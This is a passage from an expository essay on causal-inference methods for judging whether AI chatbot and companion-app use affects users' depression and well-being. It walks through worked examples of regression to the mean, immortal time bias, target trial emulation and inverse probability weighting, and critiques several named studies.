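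Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found a similar pattern in 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users of WildChat, a public collection of chats. They separated how people phrased a request from the task itself. Users kept bringing new tasks but settled on two to four ways of asking within about five sessions. Those whose phrasing varied more at first stayed longer, so long-term users differed from other users from the start, and an analyst could partly identify them from their first few sessions.

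Zhu and colleagues suspect that early sessions shape later habits. Users who wrote words like "please" in their first five sessions used them far more often in later ones. This could be because some people are simply polite, so the researchers gave each user a baseline tendency to use each word, and the association remained strong. However, their model assumes that this baseline is unrelated to what the user wrote in the first five sessions, and a habitually polite person would violate that assumption. The researchers say that their data cannot settle causal claims. WildChat's users are also unusual, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble Copilot's heaviest users.

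### Why before-and-after comparisons fail too

Following new users over time seems to avoid these problems, because each person is compared with themselves and has the same history at both measurements. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, an AI mental health app. After four weeks, average life satisfaction had risen from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home slightly more often. Answers to a question about having special abilities, which the researchers included to detect inflated self-belief, did not change.

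People tend to download a mental health app when they feel unusually bad, and most would feel somewhat better a month later without it. This is regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between two measurements, then for people who start below their group's usual average,

expected later score = usual average + r × (first score − usual average)

In the Ash study, first scores explained 28.1% of the variation in later life satisfaction, which implies a correlation of about 0.53. Nobody knows the usual average for these users, but suppose it was 6.0, which is below the international average of 6.7 that Van Swearingen and colleagues cite. Their average would then rise from 4.96 to about 5.45 even if the app had no effect, and that is almost exactly the rise the study found. If their usual average was higher than 6.0, the same data would be compatible with the app having slowed their recovery.

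A comparison group can show how large such changes are. In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program*, a non-randomised study of women with infertility, the comparison group's depression score improved by 2.16 points in two weeks, while the chatbot group's improved by 0.28. The comparison group started with worse scores, and the researchers suggest that regression to the mean may explain part of its improvement.

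Dropout can add to the apparent improvement, as in the PHQ-9 research that Tieleman and colleagues cite. The Ash study included only users who answered the questionnaire in week four. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app, and half improve by one point while half get worse by one point. A month later, 60% of those who improved are still answering, but only 40% of those who got worse. The 500 who remain show an average gain of 0.2 points, even though the average change across all 1,000 was zero.

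The people in the Ash study were active on an average of 17.7 of their first 28 days, compared with 12.4 days in a random sample of users. That sample included only people who had used the app in their fourth week, so the gap between the participants and everyone who signed up was probably larger. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge both regression to the mean and the loss of people who left early. The unchanged score for special abilities is weak evidence of safety, because anyone who became seriously deluded might have stopped answering questionnaires.

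The study also found that people who were active on more days had slightly better scores at week four, after adjustment for their first scores. Van Swearingen and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind Ash, conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. But people who are recovering may find it easier to keep up routines, including opening an app. A company could test whether encouraging regular use helps by sending reminders to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves' scores.

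### When adjustment makes things worse

Adjusting for everything in the data can make the comparison more misleading, because adjusting for a consequence of use can hide a real effect or create a false one.

Adjusting for something that chatbot use changes can hide a harm. If late-night conversations make people depressed by keeping them awake, a comparison of heavy and light users who sleep equally well will miss that harm. A chatbot could also make people unhappy by replacing the people around them. One of the Character.AI users, for example, said that they no longer talked to their husband. If this happens, adjusting for the size of users' social circles removes some of the harm from the estimate. But if lonely people seek out chatbots, the size of their social circle is a confounder, and failing to adjust for it exaggerates the harm.

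Adjusting for a variable can create a false effect if the exposure influences that variable and so does the outcome, or a cause of the outcome. Imagine 1,000 people who use a chatbot for companionship and 1,000 who use it for fun. The chatbot has no effect on anyone's well-being, and half of each group is happy (a well-being score of 6) and half unhappy (a score of 4). Among companionship users, 80% of both the happy and the unhappy people become heavy users. Among those who use it for fun, 60% of the happy people become heavy users, because they enjoy it as a hobby, but only 20% of the unhappy people do.

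| | Companionship users | Other users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 5.0 (800 people) | 5.5 (400 people) | −0.5 |
| Light use | 5.0 (200 people) | 4.7 (600 people) | +0.3 |
| Everyone | 5.0 (1,000 people) | 5.0 (1,000 people) | 0 |

Comparing everyone in the two groups gives the right answer. If the analyst compares only people with the same intensity of use, companionship seems to harm heavy users, because the heavy users in the other group are unusually cheerful hobbyists.

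Zhang and colleagues reported a pattern with the same signs. Heavier use went with higher well-being, companionship use went with lower well-being at a given intensity, and the gap was wider among more intensive users. Their coefficient for companionship as the main purpose was −0.48 when they held intensity constant, and −0.22 when they adjusted for the number of close friends and relatives instead. The example shows that the signs alone are no evidence of harm, and that the size of the association depends on which variable researchers adjust for, a choice that a survey taken at one moment cannot justify. It does not show that their result is false, since the second coefficient is still negative.

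Analysts can avoid much of this trouble by adjusting only for things measured before the exposure began, but this is hard to do with chatbots. Ash users could fill in the first questionnaire only after their first session, and had up to a week to do it, so a "baseline" score may already include some of the app's effect. Later measurements are even harder to handle, because a depression score from the second month may be both a result of the first month's conversations and a reason for the third month's.

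## How can existing data be made to imitate a randomised trial?

In a randomised trial, researchers check that someone is eligible, assign them to a group and start counting outcomes, all at the same moment. Usage logs don't mark such a moment, so an analyst has to choose one. They can easily get this wrong, for instance by measuring "baseline" mood after an app has begun to affect it, or by grouping people by what they did months later.

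Target trial emulation is a way to avoid these mistakes. The analyst first writes the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question (the target trial) and then imitates each part of it with existing data. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) divides the protocol into seven parts: eligibility, the strategies compared, assignment, follow-up, the outcome, the estimand and the analysis. If the imitation succeeds, its result should differ from the target trial's only by chance.

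### What went wrong with hormone therapy

Doctors used to prescribe hormones after the menopause partly because they seemed to protect the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled observational studies and found that women taking oestrogen with progestin had about a third less coronary heart disease than other women. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to the same combination or a placebo. The trial stopped early, after an average of 5.2 years, because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) found that heart disease was more common in the hormone group, especially in the first year.

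One likely reason for the conflict is that observational studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who never had. If the pills brought on heart attacks soon after women started them, the most susceptible women would have had their heart attacks before the researchers began counting, and the remaining users would look unusually healthy. Hernán and Robins point out that no randomised trial could make this comparison, since nobody can assign a woman today to have started hormones five years ago.

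Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed data from the Nurses' Health Study, which sends its participants a questionnaire every two years, in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*. They treated the data as a sequence of small trials. In each one, they compared eligible women who had started hormones with eligible women who had not. The table gives the rate of heart disease among hormone users relative to other women, with 95% confidence intervals. A figure above 1 means more disease among hormone users.

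| | Soon after starting | Whole follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled observational studies | – | 0.66 (0.53–0.84) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial | 1.81 (1.09–3.01), at one year | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) |
| Nurses' Health Study, new starters only | 1.42 (0.92–2.20), first two years | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |

The apparent protection largely disappeared, and a possible early harm emerged. Hernán and colleagues think most of the remaining gap between 0.96 and 1.24 comes from differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause. The ratio was 0.84 among women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 among the others. Women in the randomised trial were 63 on average.

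The reanalysis is encouraging, but the early estimate is too imprecise to rule out there being no effect, and the researchers already knew the trial's result. A correct prediction made beforehand would have been more convincing. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026) reviews how closely emulations match real trials across many fields.

Existing-user bias could easily hide a chatbot's harms too. Suppose a companion app triggers a psychiatric crisis in 1,000 of its 100,000 new users during their first month, and those 1,000 never return. A study that recruits only people who have used the app for at least six months will include none of them, and may well conclude that the app is safe.

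### A protocol for a companion app

Suppose we want to know whether starting a companion app makes adults more depressed after six months than starting another new app, such as a journaling app. The table sets out a target trial and the data needed to emulate it.

| Part of the protocol | Target trial | What usage logs supply | What researchers must link or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who have used neither kind of app in the past year | Whether the account is new | Age, and the phone's app history, because a new customer may have come from a rival app |
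| Strategies | Start a companion app, or start a journaling app and no companion app | Sessions and model versions for one company's app | Records of the other app, from its maker or from the phone |
| Assignment | Random, and people know which app they have | Date of joining, and perhaps country and device | Reasons for choosing an app that could also affect mood: past depression, loneliness, poor sleep, a recent loss |
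| Follow-up | Six months from the day of assignment | Date of the first session | A way to contact people who have left the app |
| Outcome | PHQ-9 score at six months | No direct measure | A questionnaire outside the app, plus hospital and death records for severe harms |
| Estimand | Average difference in score between starting one app and starting the other, whether or not people continue | Who stopped, and when | Repeated mood scores, if the question is about continued use |
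| Analysis | Compare the groups' average scores and correct for missing answers | Activity that may predict who fails to answer | Baseline PHQ-9 scores and the other confounders, which the emulation also has to adjust for |

No single company's logs cover both groups, so researchers might do better to recruit volunteers who share their phones' app histories, and then ask the companies for the volunteers' logs.

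Eligibility can depend only on what was true on the first day. A real trial could not require at least ten sessions, for example, because nobody knows on the first day who will reach ten. A study that applied this rule to include only people who gave the app a fair try would exclude anyone who had a bad first week and left.

The journaling app is an active comparator, meaning an alternative that people choose for similar reasons. Hernán and Robins warn that confounding can be especially serious when a study compares a treatment with no treatment. Suppose 30% of people who start a companion app have just been through a break-up, compared with 25% of those who start a journaling app and 5% of those who start neither. If a recent break-up adds 4 points to a person's PHQ-9 score and neither app has any effect, the companion group will average 1 point higher than the group that started neither,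 but only 0.2 points higher than the journaling group.

Drug researchers use the same approach. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and immune checkpoint blockade in solid tumors* (2026) studied cancer patients with depression or anxiety who were receiving immunotherapy. It compared those who took a common type of antidepressant with those who took benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, so that both groups had a psychiatric diagnosis and were taking a drug for it.

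However, an active comparator shows only how an app compares with the alternative. If journaling lowers depression scores by a point, a companion app that has no effect will look a point worse. That comparison would still help someone choosing between the two apps, but a health ministry would want to know how the companion app compares with using no app. Repeating the study with a different comparator, such as a puzzle game, would help to show whether the result depends on journaling.

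The estimand in the table is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares people by what they started, even if they soon stopped. If most people abandon companion apps within days, this effect could be close to zero even though the app harms those who stay. A per-protocol effect is the effect of starting an app and continuing to use it as the protocol requires. It is harder to estimate because people have reasons for stopping. In the Women's Health Initiative, 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them. When Manson and colleagues excluded events that occurred more than six months after a woman stopped her pills or began taking hormones outside the trial, the overall ratio rose from 1.24 to 1.50. They advised caution about the higher figure because women who stop may differ from those who continue.

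### Grouping people by what they did later

Suppose 10,000 people sign up for a companion app that has no effect on anyone. Half would use it regularly for six months if they stayed well, and the other half would lose interest early. In each half, 50 people a month go into hospital with depression and stop using the app. An analyst defines "regular users" as people still active after three months, then counts every hospital admission since sign-up.

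During the first three months, 150 of the people who would have become regular users go into hospital. They don't meet the definition of a regular user, so the analyst counts them in the other group.

| | People | Admissions in six months | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regular users" | 4,850 | 150 | 3.1% |
| Everyone else | 5,150 | 450 | 8.7% |
| All who signed up | 10,000 | 600 | 6.0% |

Regular use appears to cut the risk by almost two thirds. This is immortal time bias, named for the part of the follow-up in which, by definition, nobody in one group could have had the outcome. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which analysts define aspirin users as people who have filled at least three prescriptions. If that takes a year, no aspirin user can have died in the first year, and aspirin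 will seem to prolong life even if it does nothing.

With chatbots, the bias could also go the other way. If people used the app more as they became ill, grouping them by their total use over six months would make a harmless app look dangerous.

The simplest remedy is to group people by what they do on the first day, as in the protocol above. But researchers may want to study regular use, and on the first day everyone's data are consistent both with using the app for six months and with quitting within three. Hernán and colleagues describe a method for this called cloning. The analyst makes two copies of each person's record and assigns one to each strategy. A copy leaves the analysis when the person does something its strategy rules out. For example, if someone quits in month two, the copy assigned to regular use leaves. If someone who is still using the app goes into hospital in month two,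 the admission is counted under both strategies. The analyst then has to correct for the copies that left, because people may have quit for reasons related to their mood.

Including existing users is sometimes appropriate. Someone who already talks to an AI companion every night may care more about the effect of stopping than the effect of starting. Researchers can emulate a trial in which existing users either stop or continue, with follow-up starting at that decision. Zhao and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind, in which they paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants.

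A stopping trial can also help check a starting trial. If people who start using an app and people who stop using it both seem to become less depressed, Hernán and Robins would suspect that at least one of the comparisons is unfair. The pattern doesn't prove a mistake, because stopping may not simply reverse the effects of starting.

### Three assumptions

A well-designed emulation still depends on assumptions that random assignment would have made much safer. Let A be 1 for people who start the companion app and 0 for people who start the journaling app. Let L stand for everything the researchers measured about them beforehand, and let Y be their PHQ-9 score after six months. Then the average score if everybody had started the companion app is

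E[Y(1)] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, L = l] × P(L = l)

where the sum runs over all the values l that L can take. This is the same calculation that combined people with and without past depression in the example of heavy and light users. Doing it for the journaling app as well and subtracting gives the average effect. The calculation is correct under three assumptions.

Exchangeability means that, among people with the same L, those who chose the companion app would have had the same average score as the others if both groups had used the same app. It fails if, for instance, people who had just lost a parent were more likely to choose the companion and nobody asked about bereavement. The data can sometimes show that exchangeability fails, though they can't confirm that it holds. Hernán and Robins suggest repeating the analysis with an outcome that the treatment could not plausibly affect. If companion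 users had more hay fever, we would have reason to suspect that the groups differed from the start.

Positivity means that every type of person in the study has some chance of starting each app. If the companion app bars people under 18, there are no 16-year-old companion users to compare, and a larger sample will not help. Researchers can check the data for such gaps and limit the study to people who could have started either app.

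Consistency means that the observed score of someone who started the companion app equals their Y(1), the score they would have in the target trial if assigned to start the app. Model updates can violate this assumption, so if the company replaces its model in March, researchers should analyse people who joined before the change separately from those who joined after it.

### An emulated trial of AI use and depression

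Perlis and colleagues applied target trial emulation to AI use and depression in *BMJ Mental Health* in May 2026, using three waves of a US survey from June 2024 to January 2025. At baseline, 2,862 of the 19,099 participants (15.0%) said they used generative AI multiple times a week or more. The researchers compared changes in PHQ-9 depression scores between these frequent users and people who used it less often or not at all, but only 3,109 participants (16.3%) returned for follow-up.

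After weighting, the change in frequent users' scores differed from that in other people's by −0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59), where a negative difference favours frequent use. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the effects estimated with other definitions of the outcome. The team also used causal forests, a machine-learning method for finding groups of people in whom the effect differs, and found no significant variation (p = 0.81).

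If the assumptions hold, the interval makes an average harm of more than about 0.6 points unlikely. That is small for an individual, since *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* gives about 3.3 points as the commonly accepted threshold for a clinically meaningful change. But a small average can include large harms to a few people. If AI made 5% of frequent users 10 points worse and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.5 points, which is within the interval. The same harm to 10% of them would raise the average by 1 point, which is outside it.

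The causal forest doesn't rule out such a group. If frequent users were as common among the people who returned as at baseline, there were about 470 of them, and 5% of that is about 23 people. The method could find them only if they shared a trait that the survey measured, and even then so few people would be hard to detect. The team acknowledges that vulnerable people may be harmed, and writes in a passage quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* that it cannot rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals".

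The loss of 84% of participants is a more serious problem, because it could bias the average itself. Suppose AI makes one in ten frequent users 10 points worse, so that the true average effect is 1 point. If those people were half as likely as others to return, the average among the frequent users who did return would be only 0.53 points (0.05 × 10, divided by 0.95). The interval appears to exclude an average effect of 1 point, but it includes 0.53, so it would not rule out this harm. Weighting can correct for differences in who returned if they depend on things the survey had measured, such as age or baseline depression, but not for people dropping out because they later became depressed, unless something measured earlier predicted it.

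Frequent use at baseline also differs from starting to use AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so some of the frequent users in 2024 could have been using it for over a year. If AI had made some of them depressed in the first few weeks, their baseline scores would already have been higher, and a comparison of later changes would miss the harm. The same problem biased the hormone studies.

Three survey waves are enough to separate the timing more clearly, if enough people answer all of them. *How work hours affect well-being* (2026), an emulated trial based on a large New Zealand survey, measured people's characteristics in one wave, their working hours in the next and their well-being in a third. To study AI this way, researchers could start with people who did not use it in the first wave and compare those who had taken it up by the second with those who hadn't.

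Participants also reported their own AI use. If some misjudged it, and their errors were unrelated to changes in their mood, some people would be placed in the wrong group and any real difference between the groups would look smaller. People who started using AI during the follow-up would have a similar effect. The exposure also combined work, school and personal use, although only personal use was associated with depression in the team's cross-sectional survey. If AI harmed only people who confide in a chatbot, including people who use one to write emails would lower the estimated harm.

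The data end in January 2025, before disempowerment potential rose sharply in Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations around June of that year. The result therefore concerns the models and habits of 2024, observed for less than seven months.

Even so, the study makes it less likely that AI use caused the 1.08-point gap that Perlis and colleagues found between daily users and non-users in their cross-sectional survey. The emulated trial's estimate has the opposite sign, and the two studies' confidence intervals barely overlap. The studies did not compare the same groups, since the emulated trial counted people who used AI several times a week as frequent users and compared them with a group that included light users. That alone should make the difference smaller, but would not necessarily eliminate it.

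If depression leads people to use AI, or if loneliness leads to both, frequent users will have higher scores at any one time but need not get worse faster than others. The two studies found this pattern. Explaining it as a harm of AI requires a further assumption, such as that the damage happens early and then stops, or that people who got worse were more likely to drop out of the studies. Both are possible, so the emulated trial doesn't settle whether AI causes harm. But on this evidence, confounding and reverse causation better explain the survey's association among ordinary adult users. The team's conclusion that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most US adults is reasonable for average effects in 2024, but it has little bearing on heavy companionship use.

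### A possible study of teenagers

Parikh and colleagues outline a study of adolescents, a group for whom the worry is greater. It would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression and measure their chatbot use over twelve months through self-reports and logs collected automatically from their phones. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, the adolescent version of the PHQ-9. The researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and peer relationships.

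This would improve on the survey data in several ways, especially by measuring use directly, but turning this outline into a target trial would require further decisions. A teenager who has never seen a doctor can be depressed without a diagnosis, so the study should also exclude anyone who already scores 11 or more at the start. Otherwise it would count some existing episodes as new.

The study also needs a starting point and a comparison. Parikh and colleagues note that two thirds of US teenagers have already used AI chatbots. Those who haven't may be unusual, and a study limited to them would be slow to recruit. A study could instead enrol teenagers who already use a general chatbot and compare those who start a companion app with those who start another new app. Or it could compare existing companion users who stop with those who continue.

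If analysts group teenagers by their average use over the twelve months of exposure, someone who becomes depressed in month three and then talks to a chatbot every night will count as a heavy user, although most of that use came after the depression. Hernán and colleagues list average use after the start of follow-up among the definitions that cause immortal time bias. Parikh and colleagues call for methods that treat exposure as changing over time, which in principle avoids this problem because analysts can relate each month's use to what happens afterwards.

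They also want to separate the effect of chatbots from the effect of the activities that chatbots replace. But a parent deciding whether to allow an app would want to know its total effect, including any harm from spending fewer evenings with friends. To estimate that total effect, the study should adjust for friendships only as they were before the teenager started using the app.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of teenagers in the comparison group have a new depressive episode during the year, and the companion app raises this to 12%. Researchers would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group at the end of the year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the groups were perfectly comparable. If they lost participants at the same rate as the adult survey did, they would have to enrol more than 23,000 in each group, and those who stayed might still be the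 ones harmed least. It would be better to spend the money on keeping in touch with fewer participants, and to get consent at the start to follow their health records if they stop answering.

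## What if mood and chatbot use drive each other?

Someone who feels low may talk to a chatbot more. The conversations may then change how they feel, which affects how much they use it the following week. Mood is therefore a confounder, because it influences both later use and the final outcome, but it is also a step on the causal path, because earlier use may have changed it. Comparing people by the pattern of use they started on the first day avoids this problem, but it can't estimate the effect of months of heavy use, because people decide again every week whether to continue.

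The textbook *Causal Inference* calls this treatment-confounder feedback. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* gives an example from research on medicines. Taking antidepressants early in pregnancy affects a woman's later symptoms, which affect whether she keeps taking them. Ignoring the symptoms leaves confounding in the estimate, but adjusting for them in the ordinary way removes part of the drug's effect.

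### Three answers from the same data

Imagine 2,000 people, half of whom start using a chatbot heavily in week 0 for reasons unrelated to their mood. In week 1, 50% of these heavy users have low mood, compared with 20% of the others. Of the people with low mood, 80% use the chatbot heavily in week 1, compared with 20% of the rest. The final depression score is 9 for people who had low mood in week 1 and 5 for everyone else.

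If everyone had used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, half would have had low mood, and the average score would have been 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7.0. If nobody had used it heavily in either week, a fifth would have had low mood, and the average would have been 5 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.8. The true effect of heavy use in both weeks, compared with neither, is therefore 1.2 points.

An analyst with only the records can see that 500 people used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, 680 in neither week, and 820 in just one.

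| Use in weeks 0 and 1 | Mood in week 1 | People | Final score | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, heavy | Low | 400 | 9 | 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Heavy, heavy | Not low | 100 | 5 | 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 | 1,000 |
| Light, light | Low | 40 | 9 | 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 | 400 |
| Light, light | Not low | 640 | 5 | 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 | 1,600 |

The raw average is (400 × 9 + 100 × 5) / 500 = 8.2 for the always-heavy group and (40 × 9 + 640 × 5) / 680 = 5.2 for the never-heavy group. The difference is about 3.0 points, two and a half times the true effect, because people with low mood were more likely than others to continue heavy use.

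Adjusting for mood means comparing people whose mood was the same in week 1. Those with low mood all score 9 and the rest all score 5, however much they used the chatbot, so the estimated effect is 0. The chatbot harmed people by lowering their mood, so adjusting for mood removes that harm from the estimate.

Inverse probability weighting uses mood to calculate how likely each person's pattern of use was, then leaves mood out of the comparison. A heavy user who didn't have low mood in week 1 had only a 20% chance of continuing, so each of the 100 who did continue also represents several similar people who stopped. After weighting, the always-heavy average is (1,000 × 9 + 1,000 × 5) / 2,000 = 7.0 and the never-heavy average is (400 × 9 + 1,600 × 5) / 2,000 = 5.8, which gives the correct difference of 1.2.

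The raw comparison can even show an effect in the wrong direction. In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) made up an example of 15,000 people in which an exposure at two points in time cut the risk of a bad outcome by 18 percentage points. The raw comparison showed a rise of 12 points, ordinary adjustment showed no effect, and weighting recovered the true reduction.

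Ordinary adjustment can also create a false effect, as it did in the example of companionship users and cheerful hobbyists. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) shows that the same bias arises over time when an unrecorded factor affects both the confounder and the outcome. Here, money worries could affect both mood in week 1 and the final score.

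*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) shows how much weighting can matter with real data. The study followed 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started zidovudine, an early HIV drug, and 750 died. Men with few CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, were more likely to start the drug and more likely to die, and the drug in turn affected their CD4 counts. Men on zidovudine died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. Weighting to account for changes in their health over time reduced it to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.96), so the drug appeared to lower the death rate.

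### The general formula

Let Aₖ be a person's use in week k, and let Lₖ be everything the researchers measured about them just before it, including mood. The person's weight is

W = ∏ₖ 1 / P(Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁, L₀, …, Lₖ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the weeks. Each probability is the chance that someone with the same history would have used the chatbot as this person did that week. Researchers usually estimate these probabilities with a regression that predicts each week's use from past use and mood.

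Multiplying over many weeks can produce enormous weights, so Robins and colleagues recommend "stabilised" weights, which replace the 1 on top with the probability of that week's use given past use alone:

SW = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁) / P(Aₖ | A₀, …, Aₖ₋₁, L₀, …, Lₖ)

In the chatbot example, stabilising the weights narrows their range in the table from 2.5–10 to about 0.6–3.4 and still gives an effect of 1.2. In the zidovudine study, the unstabilised weights gave almost the same ratio but a wider confidence interval, from 0.54 to 1.05, which would not have ruled out the possibility that the drug had no effect.

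A longer study also has too many patterns of use to compare one by one. There are four patterns over two weeks, but 4,096 over twelve. Researchers therefore assume a simpler relationship between use and outcome, which statisticians call a marginal structural model. For example, they might assume that each week of heavy use adds the same amount to the final score. In the two-week example, that model would estimate 0.6 points per week. It would correctly estimate the difference between heavy use in both weeks and heavy use in neither, but it would be wrong about people who used the chatbot heavily in only one week, because all of the harm came from heavy use in week 0.

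Weights can also correct for dropout, including when copies of a person's records leave an emulated trial because that person quits. Robins and colleagues treat staying in the study as another exposure. If people with a certain recorded history have a 50% chance of answering the final questionnaire, each one who answers counts twice.

The main alternative to weighting is the g-formula, which James Robins first proposed in 1986, according to *Time-varying confounding*. For the two-week example, it is

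E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σ E[Y | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁] × P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀)

where the sum runs over low and normal mood. It gives 9 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.0 for always and 9 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8 for never. Ordinary adjustment goes wrong because it uses the same share of low mood for both groups, the overall 35%, and so gets 6.4 for each.

Weighting needs a good model of how mood affects use, whereas the g-formula needs good models of how use affects mood and how both affect the outcome. Running both methods helps to check these models, because a large difference between the estimates suggests that at least one model is wrong. But the estimates can agree and still be wrong, because both methods assume exchangeability in every week. An unrecorded break-up in week 1, for example, could bias both estimates.

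### When weighting fails

Weighting requires positivity in every week. Suppose everyone with low mood in week 1 had used the chatbot heavily. The group that never used it heavily would then include none of these people, so its average would be 5.0 instead of 5.8, and the estimated effect would rise to 2.0. Robins and colleagues give the example of factory workers, who have no exposure to an industrial chemical while they are off work. Similarly, a chatbot user in a hospital ward without a phone can't use the chatbot. For such data, Robins and colleagues recommend g-estimation instead.

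The estimate also becomes unstable when nearly everyone with low mood uses the chatbot heavily. If 99% of them did, only two people in the never-heavy group would have low mood, and each would have a weight of 200. If one of those two scored 20 instead of 9, the group's average would rise by 1.1 points and the estimated effect would fall from 1.2 to 0.1. Analysts can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but reintroduces some of the confounding.

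The weights are also only as accurate as the measurement of mood. Suppose a company infers mood from the chats, since it has them for every week, using a classifier that misses half of the people with low mood but never mislabels anyone else. Weighting by its labels would give an effect of 2.5 points in the example, not much better than the raw 3.0. Real classifiers could do worse, because heavy users supply more text and people who didn't open the app supply none. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. They want researchers to measure people directly, for instance by asking them how certain they are of a belief or how they slept that night.

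Finally, researchers need to measure mood and use often enough to know which changed first. Morrin and colleagues describe users who deteriorate over days or weeks. With a survey about the past four months, researchers can't tell whether someone became low before or after turning to a chatbot.

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The surveys were four months apart and asked about the previous four months, and 979 people completed all four, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). Emotional isolation, measured with a single question, predicted more social use of chatbots four months later, and social use predicted more isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected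 predicted more use, but use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, which comes from one question in an analysis that Folk and Dunn call exploratory.

### A year with Character.AI

The team behind the Character.AI survey also followed users of the platform over time. In *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues questioned 1,182 American adults, then questioned 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions, each scored from 1 to 7, on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness. They also measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how willing they were to confide in them. By the second survey, 108 of the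 439 had stopped using the platform, and the researchers counted their use at that point as zero.

The table shows how much well-being at follow-up changed, in standard deviations, for each additional standard deviation of use at follow-up, after adjustment for earlier well-being and use.

| Use at follow-up | All 439 people (95% interval) | The 331 who still used chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.04) |
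| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.01) |
| Companionship, from users' ratings | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to confide | −0.07 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.02) |

These associations are small. Judging by the published spread of answers to the six questions, −0.08 corresponds to about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

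A bigger problem is that the study measured later use and later well-being in the same survey. Someone whose life got much worse in month ten may be both unhappier and talking to chatbots more in month twelve. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier doesn't correct for this. Use at the first survey came before the outcome, but its direct association with later well-being was only −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06). Because the model holds later use constant, this estimate leaves out any effect that earlier use had by changing later use.

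Zhang and colleagues put more weight on an indirect association of −0.03, which runs from early use through later use to lower well-being. They multiplied the association between early and later use (0.42) by the −0.08 in the table to get it. Reverse causation could produce the same result. If heavy users tend to stay heavy users, and unhappy people use chatbots more, the product will be negative even if chatbots harm nobody.

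According to the paper's abstract, the lower well-being is mainly due to less time with other people. More intensive users did spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But time in person accounts for only −0.02 of the association, and −0.06 remains after adjusting for it. That remainder is most of the association, though it is no longer statistically significant. The study measured time in person only at follow-up, so isolation could have come before the chatbot use.

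The researchers tried to address the timing with a simulation. They replaced use at follow-up with a mixture of use at the two surveys, as if they had measured it at some point in between. They repeated the analysis with different mixtures and added random error. The association was negative every time, but it weakened as the first survey's share of the mixture grew.

This shows that the direction of the association doesn't depend on one particular mixture or on modest errors in measuring use, but it settles little about cause and effect. The simulated values contain no new information about what people did during the year, and any effect of mood on use remains in every mixture that includes some follow-up use. Unhappiness leading to use could explain the weakening, but so could a harm from use that fades within months.

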